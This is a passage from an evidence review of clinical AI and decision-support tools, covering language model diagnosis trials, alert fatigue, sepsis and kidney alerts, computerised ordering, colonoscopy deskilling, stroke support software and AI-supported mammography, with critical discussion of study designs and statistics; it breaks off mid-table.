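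Saving almost two minutes per case is a benefit if accuracy stays the same. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students with a language model were more accurate than both the control group and the model alone, but they took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 in the control group. The students may have used the model to think the case through, while the physicians in ALLIANCE used it to finish sooner. However, the two trials tested different users, so we cannot tell whether the extra time explains the gain in accuracy.

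### When staff stop paying attention

*Alert fatigue* occurs when staff receive so many alerts that they begin to dismiss them without much thought. In a 2017 study of US primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder per visit.

False alarms make this worse. At Michigan, 12% of the alerts from the original Epic Sepsis Model were correct. A nurse who received one such alert per shift would see a correct one about every eight shifts, and there is a 28% chance that ten in a row would be false. The nurse might understandably stop hurrying to check the alerts, but then patients who do have sepsis would also wait longer.

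Staff can also stop using a tool that gives good advice. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in Nature Medicine, tested software called SHAKED in a hospital emergency department for four weeks. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Use still fell from 68% to 30% during the study.

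Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight. Doctors were more likely to use it for radiology consultations, so they may have saved it for decisions where they expected it to be worth the effort.

Yesil blames tiredness for the falling use, but this can explain only part of it, because doctors are presumably no more tired at the same point of a shift in week four than in week one. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors decided the software did not help enough. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours both in the unit with SHAKED and in a parallel unit without it. Low use may have hidden a benefit, but the length of stay also depends on things the software cannot change, such as how many beds are free.

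### Missing information and conditions on site

Physicians can paste a complete case into a model only after someone has questioned and examined the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of language models usually start after this work. It cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases. A test that provides the history therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis.

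Hospital software can lack information too. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, note that developers often assume a test result is available as soon as staff take the sample, although the laboratory reports it later. They also describe two patients with the same current readings, one recovering and the other getting worse. A model that uses only current readings will make the same prediction for both.

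Local conditions sometimes prevent a tool from giving an answer. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how 11 Thai clinics used the company's eye-screening software. It analysed photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and had been very accurate in earlier tests. In the clinics, nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they could not darken, and the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess. This is a sensible precaution, but patients whose images were rejected then needed to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

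### Would a stronger model solve these problems?

Goh and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, and Bean and colleagues collected theirs between August and October 2024. Current models are much stronger, so the results may not apply to them.

A model with more medical knowledge would have done little to help Bean's participants name a relevant condition. Given the full scenario, the models alone named one in 94.9% of cases, so a perfect model could have added only about five percentage points. Participants using the models named one about 60 points less often than the models alone. More medical knowledge could have helped more with the choice of service, which the models alone got right only 56.3% of the time.

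A newer model might also ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned and recommend one clear action instead of offering several possibilities. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that general progress is unlikely to produce these behaviors, because developers train models to continue a text and to be helpful, and neither goal teaches a model to notice what a patient has left out.

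AI designed to interview patients can already gather much of the information needed. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a system called AMIE questioned real patients by text chat at a primary care clinic. Its possible diagnoses and management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although AMIE had no access to health records. This is good evidence that better AI can reduce missing information. The study did not establish whether patients made better decisions as a result.

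Tests of newer chatbots for the public are harder to interpret. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of emergencies, when the patient should have gone to hospital immediately. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this result comes from four written cases, each in 16 versions, and that 33 of the 64 answers were wrong. OpenAI replied that people normally use the product to answer follow-up questions rather than to get a single response (Advisory Board, 2026).

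These criticisms are fair, but they do not show that people do well with the chatbot, which would have to be tested in a trial with human users. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025, compared the language model DeepSeek with a search engine. Its results should give a better idea of how well the public does with a more recent model.

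A stronger model would reduce the harm from bad advice even if doctors trusted it more. In the example of 100 cases, the doctor accepted two of five wrong suggestions. If a stronger model made only one wrong suggestion, the doctor would accept at most one. But a doctor who accepted it would no longer be a safeguard against the model's remaining errors. Hospitals that rely on doctors to catch the model's mistakes should test whether doctors do so, for example by including known errors in practice cases.

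A stronger model could also reduce alert fatigue by sending fewer false alarms, though most alerts from even the second version of Epic's sepsis model were false. Better image analysis might have let the Thai clinics use some of the rejected photographs, but their internet connection would still have been slow.

A tool like SHAKED would gain the least from greater accuracy. Reviewers approved of 99 of its 100 sampled outputs, which left almost nothing to improve by that measure, but the doctors had stopped opening it. Its developers would probably learn more by asking them why.

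## Looking for harm in the rest of the process

A tool that doctors have stopped opening does little harm beyond its cost, but one they follow can change care in ways its developers did not plan. The tool's own results will not show those changes. Four studies found signs of harm from such changes. The evidence in each has gaps, but together they suggest what a hospital should measure besides the step it is trying to improve.

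### A block on a dangerous drug combination

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, yet some clinicians kept prescribing them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, mostly junior doctors, at two hospitals to either the usual phone call or a stronger measure, a computer block.

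If a clinician in the block group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the order did not go through. The clinician could get around the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason only seven times.

The block changed prescribing as intended. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 recorded occasions in the control group when the alert would have appeared. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined.

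The university's ethics board had been so sure the block would work that it first questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It approved the trial with a plan for the researchers to check every month for patients who had missed a drug they needed. They found four in the block group:

- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- One critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic to prevent infection.
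- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The board stopped the trial after about six months. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed. Still, the alerts concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 got a needed drug late or not at all.

These cases probably counted as successes on the main measure, because a clinician who gives up on a necessary drug also does not reorder it within ten minutes. Only the monthly checks could show whether the block had prevented a dangerous order or delayed a necessary one.

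The trial does not show that the block did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many bled. If the block prevented even one or two serious bleeds, it may have been worth some delays, especially if the hospital could have made it easier to override.

### Kidney alerts and deaths at two hospitals

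Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It affects about 15% of hospital patients and often causes no symptoms, so doctors can miss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a pop-up alert at six hospitals in the northeastern United States. Software randomly assigned 6,030 patients with the condition to the alert or to usual care. The alert appeared when anyone who could write orders opened the patient's record. It offered a list of tests but no advice specific to the patient.

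Clinicians responded modestly to the alert. They recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients with the alert and 63.0% of those without it, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively. The main outcome (worsening of the kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days) occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it.

Results differed between hospitals, but the average did not show this. The table shows deaths within 14 days. The relative risk is the risk with the alert divided by the risk without it.

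| | Patients | Deaths with alert | Deaths without alert | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 6,030 | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) | |

The two non-teaching hospitals had only 13% of the patients, and the finding depends on 92 deaths. Before the alert started at these two hospitals, Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups, so a large difference between some pair of groups is less surprising than it looks.

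Chance is not a very convincing explanation either. Before the trial, 8.6% of patients with kidney injury at these two hospitals had died within 14 days, the same share as in the usual care group, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk to 1.58, but the interval (1.08 to 2.31) still excluded 1, the value for no effect. Wilson and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for further research and consider it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. That seems right to me, given that the result rests on 92 deaths.

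The researchers also looked for a cause of the deaths. Extra fluid can overload a sick patient's heart and lungs, but accounting for fluids did not explain them. Neither did drugs, consultations with kidney specialists, the type of clinician who received the alert, or the number of other alerts. "We don't have one clear culprit," Wilson said in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021).

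The alert may have prompted clinicians to act when waiting would have been better, or the larger hospitals may have had safeguards that caught the resulting mistakes. The alert may also have distracted clinicians from more urgent problems, though it probably took up little of their time. The system generated 226,316 alerts, including silent ones for the usual care group. If clinicians saw half of them and spent 15 seconds on each, the total would be about 45 minutes a day across all six hospitals. Any harm from distraction would therefore have to come mainly from interruptions at bad moments.

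An independent safety board reviewed the data four times during the trial but did not analyze the hospitals separately. Because overall death rates were nearly identical, the board had little chance of noticing a problem at two of the hospitals.

Later research has not settled whether such alerts can be dangerous in some hospitals. The introduction to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial, reports that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies of kidney alerts found better outcomes for patients. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable, and one found more dialysis among patients on surgical wards.

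*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but kidney injuries progressed less often. Patients also had more dialysis, which could mean timely treatment or overtreatment. Like the average in Wilson's trial, a pooled average cannot rule out harm at particular hospitals. Wilson's team has since tested more specific alerts, about the drugs a patient is taking, in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*.

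### Child deaths after a new ordering system

Alerts like these usually run inside a computerised ordering system, which clinicians use to order drugs and tests. Introducing such a system can change far more than how orders are written. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) studied a US children's hospital that switched to one over six days, hoping to reduce medical errors and deaths.

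The study included 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months afterwards, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for other differences between the children, the odds ratio for death after the switch compared with before was 3.28 (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

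In a reply, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, stress how much else the hospital changed at the same time:

- Staff could no longer send orders before the child had arrived and was in the admissions system.
- Drugs came from a central pharmacy instead of a satellite one.
- Nurses and doctors were farther apart while doctors wrote orders.
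- Staff throughout the hospital took on different roles to support the system.

Carr and First (2014) add in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* that doctors spent more time entering orders and less time caring for patients. For a critically ill child, delays of a few minutes at several of these points could matter a great deal.

Schneider and colleagues defend the software well, since a hospital could use it and still let staff prepare orders before a child arrives. Their argument is weaker as a defence of the project, because the children were treated under the software and the new working arrangements together. A trial of the software alone would not have shown what happened to them.

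Other hospitals had better results. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no association between order entry and higher mortality in another children's intensive care unit. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2010) reported that deaths at a third hospital fell by 20% over 18 months, though other improvements there may have contributed.

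None of the three hospitals introduced its system at random, so something else may explain the rise as well as the fall. Han's comparison has a particular weakness because some childhood illnesses are seasonal and five months cannot cover every season. The better results elsewhere make it unlikely that computerised ordering is dangerous in itself, but they do not show that introducing it in six days, with the changes Han's hospital made, was safe.

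### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

A tool can also affect cases in which nobody uses it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres began using software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on some days and off others as part of a larger trial, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced the software.

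| | Colonoscopies | Doctor found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the markings and searched less attentively without them.

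Even a fall of 1.6 points, the lower limit of the interval, would mean that doctors missed every adenoma in about one additional patient per 60.

The result also makes trials of the software harder to interpret. In the later period, detection was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, but the rate with AI was still 3.1 percentage points lower than before AI was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. However, if regular use of AI makes doctors worse at detection when they work without it, trials that switch it on and off will overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the average gain of 8.1 percentage points in earlier randomised trials.

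The fall may matter less for patients than it first appears, because doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, per colonoscopy in both periods. But these growths are uncommon, so the study could easily have missed a modest change.

The strongest objections concern what else changed at the centres. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients from the waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results were partly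 luck. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

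| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI compared with before was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a small loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. The two studies measured detection differently, so the comparison is rough.

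The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may have relied on it too little to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 months of further practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors' growing experience makes that result hard to interpret too.

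Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that losing practice at one task is not always harmful, because doctors can give more attention to other tasks. They say the loss becomes unsafe if the software fails or misleads doctors who can no longer manage without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for more rigorous trials.

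### Side effects and how to measure them

These studies point to five side effects that a hospital could look for with almost any tool.

| Side effect | How it could arise | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attention taken from other patients | Alerts interrupt staff who are caring for someone else | Waiting times and deaths among patients on the same wards who trigger no alerts |
| Lost informal checks | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists talk to each other less | Errors that reach patients, alongside errors that colleagues catch first |
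| Delay | A block or a new procedure holds up a necessary drug | Time from the decision to treat to the first dose, including the longest delays |
| Overtreatment | Staff act on findings that would never have caused harm | Drugs and procedures given to people who turn out not to need them |
| Loss of skill | Staff practise a task less or search less carefully | Performance on randomly chosen days without the tool, compared with performance before it arrived |

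Harm to other patients is easy to miss in a trial that randomly assigns individual patients. The same doctors treat both groups, so if alerts distract them, patients in the comparison group may suffer too, and the difference between the groups will be smaller than the actual harm. A hospital has to compare whole wards with and without the tool to detect this.

Informal checks leave few records. In Philadelphia, the usual phone call gave the pharmacist a chance to discuss the patient with the doctor, while the block left it to the doctor to call. A hospital can count how often pharmacists and nurses question an order, but a lower number could mean fewer mistakes or fewer people looking for them, so the hospital also needs to know how many mistakes reach patients.

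Averages are a poor way to detect delays. Four long delays among 52 patients would barely change the median time to treatment, so someone has to look at the longest waits individually and ask why they happened.

Overtreatment is convenient to measure in colonoscopy because a laboratory can examine each removed polyp. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors using AI remove about 11% to 39% more polyps that could not have become cancer. If doctors normally remove 20 such polyps per 100 examinations, they would remove 22 to 28 with AI. Each removal carries a small risk, and no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces colorectal cancer.

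A tool that aims to reduce treatment needs to be checked for harm from too little treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, mentions an alert intended to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery. Surgical wound infections increased after the alert was introduced. However, most of the studies in the review that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit.

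To test for loss of skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it. A hospital should start measuring before introducing the tool, and preferably also follow a similar site that does not use it. If the Polish researchers had followed centres without AI over the same months, they could have seen whether detection fell there too.

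Finding no harm in a small group of patients is weak reassurance. If a hospital checks *n* patients and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 patients without a serious delay, for example, the rate of serious delays could still be as high as one in 100. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 patients and find no serious delays.

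## Changing the work around the tool so that patients benefit

A tool should help patients as well as avoid harming them. Many tools that seem to have helped patients came with changes to the work around them, such as a rule about who must respond to an alert. Some hospitals changed very little, while others used software for a task that a radiologist had previously done.

### Warnings added to ordinary care

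A hospital can add a warning without changing anything else. The 2026 review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial in which Scott and colleagues tested warnings of septic shock, dangerously low blood pressure caused by sepsis. Sites began showing clinicians the warnings at different times, in random order. About 39% of patients received the early treatment that the trial measured, whether or not clinicians could see the warnings, and patients did not get antibiotics noticeably sooner when they could.

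Sometimes a warning changes what staff do but has no clear effect on survival. *Assessing the early sepsis warning system in the emergency department* reports that the share of patients given a lactate test rose from 10% to 39% after a department introduced a warning system. Fewer patients went to intensive care, but 8.9% of patients died in hospital before the change and 8.4% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

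There may also be little delay left to remove. Taj and colleagues include a Thai trial in which a sepsis alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, but the median wait fell only from 50 minutes to 46.

### A simple score with required answers

SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals, used a much cruder score than the Epic Sepsis Model. As Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, a patient got one point for a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, one for taking at least 22 breaths a minute and one for reduced alertness. Two points within 12 hours triggered an alert, and staff then had to respond:

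- The nurse had to inform the patient's doctors and record that one of them had received the message.
- A pop-up asked the doctor to assess the patient and record whether the condition looked like sepsis. "Yes" silenced the alert for 24 hours and "no" for 12. If the doctor chose "remind me later", the message came back the next time a doctor opened the record.
- The nurse in charge of the ward received the alert on a mobile device.
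- Every two weeks, the wards received feedback on how many alerts staff had answered and how quickly.

SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the tool, in random order. The software first ran silently on all 45 wards, then displayed alerts on five more wards at each step. Critical Care Reviews summarises the results for 60,055 patients admitted between October 2019 and July 2021.

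| Share of patients | With alerts | Without alerts | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Needed drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Had an emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| Started dialysis or similar treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
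| Caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection linked to antibiotics | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

The first two ratios are relative risks and the others are odds ratios, which are nearly the same for events this rare.

About the same share of patients died in both groups, yet the adjusted risk was 15% lower with the alerts. This can happen because a stepped-wedge trial has more patients without the tool at the start and more with it at the end. If the second half of the trial were more dangerous for everyone, for example, more of the patients with the tool would face that higher risk, which could hide the tool's benefit in the unadjusted death rates.

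| Deaths | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 400 of 20,000 (2.0%) | 170 of 10,000 (1.7%) |
| Second half | 400 of 10,000 (4.0%) | 680 of 20,000 (3.4%) |
| Whole trial | 800 of 30,000 (2.7%) | 850 of 30,000 (2.8%) |

The alerts cut the risk of death by 15% in each half, but the totals don't show this because most patients with alerts came in during the half when the risk of death was higher. SCREEN, which overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, had a similar imbalance. In the group with alerts, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems.

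The researchers therefore had to adjust for time, and the estimated benefit depends entirely on how well they did so. The size of the estimate gives some reason for doubt. With alerts, 937 patients died. If the true ratio is 0.85, about 1,102 would have died without alerts, so the alerts prevented about 165 deaths.

Treatment changed less than such a large benefit would suggest. Among patients who met the alert criteria, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. New antibiotics were given to 80.8% of patients with visible alerts and 72.2% of those without. Across the 4,299 patients with visible alerts, that is about 330 more who received early fluids and 370 more who received antibiotics. These treatments would have to work remarkably well to save 165 lives. Staff may also have watched the patients more closely,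 which these figures don't measure, but the adjustment may instead overstate the benefit.

By the same kind of calculation, about 200 more patients started dialysis because of the alerts. Some of them might otherwise have died before they needed it. The extra bowel infections are easier to explain, because doctors gave more patients antibiotics.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* also objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. The article calls the benefit minuscule, at one death prevented per 1,000 patients, but this figure comes from the unadjusted death rates, which were slightly higher with the alerts. The adjusted estimate is one death prevented per 206 patients. A benefit of that size would be well worth having from such a simple score, so the main doubt about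 SCREEN is whether the benefit is real.

### Answered and unanswered alerts

The best-known result for a machine-learning sepsis alert comes from a weaker comparison. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues reported on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted risk of dying in hospital about 19% lower than patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time.

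All of these patients had an alert, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened without one. The same pattern could have appeared even if the alerts helped nobody. Doctors probably confirm an alert fastest when sepsis is obvious, and they might have treated those patients quickly anyway. A late confirmation can mean that the symptoms were confusing or the ward was overstretched, and either could raise the risk of death. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but only with the information in their records.

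Randomised trials leave the effect of sepsis alerts uncertain. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven trials with 3,409 patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, close to SCREEN's result, but the interval ran from 0.60 to 1.18. Patients in the alert groups received antibiotics only about five minutes sooner on average. The search for trials ended in June 2024, before SCREEN was published.

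Kshatri's letter *From AUC to Action* (2026) cites a more favourable meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies, with a risk ratio for death of 0.81 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.91). Ein Alshaeba and colleagues found only seven randomised trials in any setting, so most of those 22 studies were probably not randomised.

Arabi and colleagues point out in their plan for SCREEN that comparing sepsis death rates before and after an alert is introduced can mislead, because the alert may lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and 20 of them die. After it introduces an alert, staff also diagnose 50 milder cases, one of which is fatal. The death rate among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to 14% (21 of 150), even if the alert has not saved anyone.

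### Alerts that bring help to the patient

A hospital can send the alert to someone whose job is to deal with it, rather than to a busy doctor. In the US trial in which patients with a sepsis flag spent more days alive and out of hospital, the software also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, a much larger reduction than in the Thai trial.

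RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends software alerts directly to its rapid response teams, the critical care staff who go to ward patients whose condition is getting worse. Pennic (2026) describes the arrangement in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. The software, the Epic Deterioration Index, recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and messages the team's mobile devices if the score passes 60. It sends no message about patients who already receive intensive care or comfort care, or who had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

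The group first tried the tool at one hospital and adjusted it because it was too sensitive, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Nahass and colleagues (2026) then compared outcomes before and after the rollout for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the results:

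- Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the adjusted odds of death were 18% lower.
- The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.
- Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly, so the extra calls did not simply move the pressure there.

The extra visits alone are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. After adjustment, deaths fell by roughly 3 percentage points while visits rose by 12, so about one in four additional visits would have had to save a life. The teams may also have reached other patients earlier. The researchers attribute the fall to the whole programme, including staff training and greater awareness, but without a comparison group they cannot rule out unrelated improvements. The high-risk group may also have changed, because if staff measured vital signs more often after the rollout, some less seriously ill patients may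 have crossed the threshold.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* tested a different response to the same index and deals with some of these problems. It compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. These patients are nearly alike, but only scores above the threshold prompted a short meeting between nurse and doctor. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation*, the share of patients whose care had to be escalated was 10.4 percentage points lower with the intervention. This is better evidence than a comparison of two periods, but it applies only to patients near the threshold, and the sickest patients have much higher scores.

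Hospitals can also have someone review the software's alerts before they reach the clinical team. In Escobar, Liu and colleagues' *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), nurses working remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients and contacted the rapid response team when necessary. The programme was associated with fewer deaths, though the study was not a randomised trial. The review costs money but spares ward staff many false alarms.

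Evidence that an alert saved lives is more convincing if the study also shows earlier treatment. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 study of Korean hospitals that introduced the software at different times, did not establish this. Among patients with sepsis, 6.7% died in hospital with the software and 9.8% without it, and the difference remained after adjustment. Among patients with alerts, doctors stepped up antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner and began intensive treatment 16 hours sooner, but neither difference was statistically significant.

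### Stroke support across several steps

GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a Chinese trial, tested software that supported several steps of stroke care by analysing brain scans, classifying the cause of the stroke and recommending treatment. The cause matters because a patient whose clot formed in the heart usually needs different drugs from one with a narrowed artery. Doctors received training, and the software was part of each hospital's information system, according to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*.

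*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports results for 21,603 patients at 77 randomly assigned hospitals. The main outcome was a new vascular event, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or death from a vascular cause.

| | With the software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% |
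| Recommended items of care that patients received | 91.4% | 89.8% |

The hazard ratio at three months, which compares how fast events occurred in the two groups, was 0.74 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.93). This is one of the best results for any decision support tool, because the trial was large and randomised and measured an outcome that matters to patients.

Deaths and disability did not differ significantly. NeurologyLive's *AI-Based Support System Provides Significant Benefits*, which covers results from a 2024 conference, reports disability at three months in 11.8% of patients with the software and 9.6% without it. The odds ratio was 1.24 (interval 0.97 to 1.59), so the trial does not rule out a considerable increase in disability.

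One physician who commented on the paper suggested that the software mainly helped to prevent further strokes rather than treat the first one, which causes most of the disability. With the software, there were about 10 fewer events per 1,000 patients. Even if each of those events would have disabled someone, preventing them would have lowered the disability rate by only one percentage point, which is hard to detect. That explains why a benefit might not appear, but not why disability was higher with the software.

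It is also unclear how the software prevented the events. Patients received about 124 more items of recommended care per 1,000 people. For this extra care alone to explain the result, every dozen items would have had to prevent one event. Doctors may have chosen better drugs once they knew the cause of a stroke, which a checklist of care items could miss. Doctors also knew which group their hospital was in, and care after discharge may have differed between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence for the package of software and training in China, but hospitals that already treat stroke differently may gain less or more.

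### Replacing one of two readers

Computer-aided detection changed the work of reading mammograms only slightly. The software marked suspicious areas, and radiologists still read every image. In a 2007 study of 43 US clinics, Joshua Fenton and colleagues found more biopsies with the software but no increase in cancers detected. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 digital mammograms read with and without such software. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it.

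The larger change came in MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
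|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

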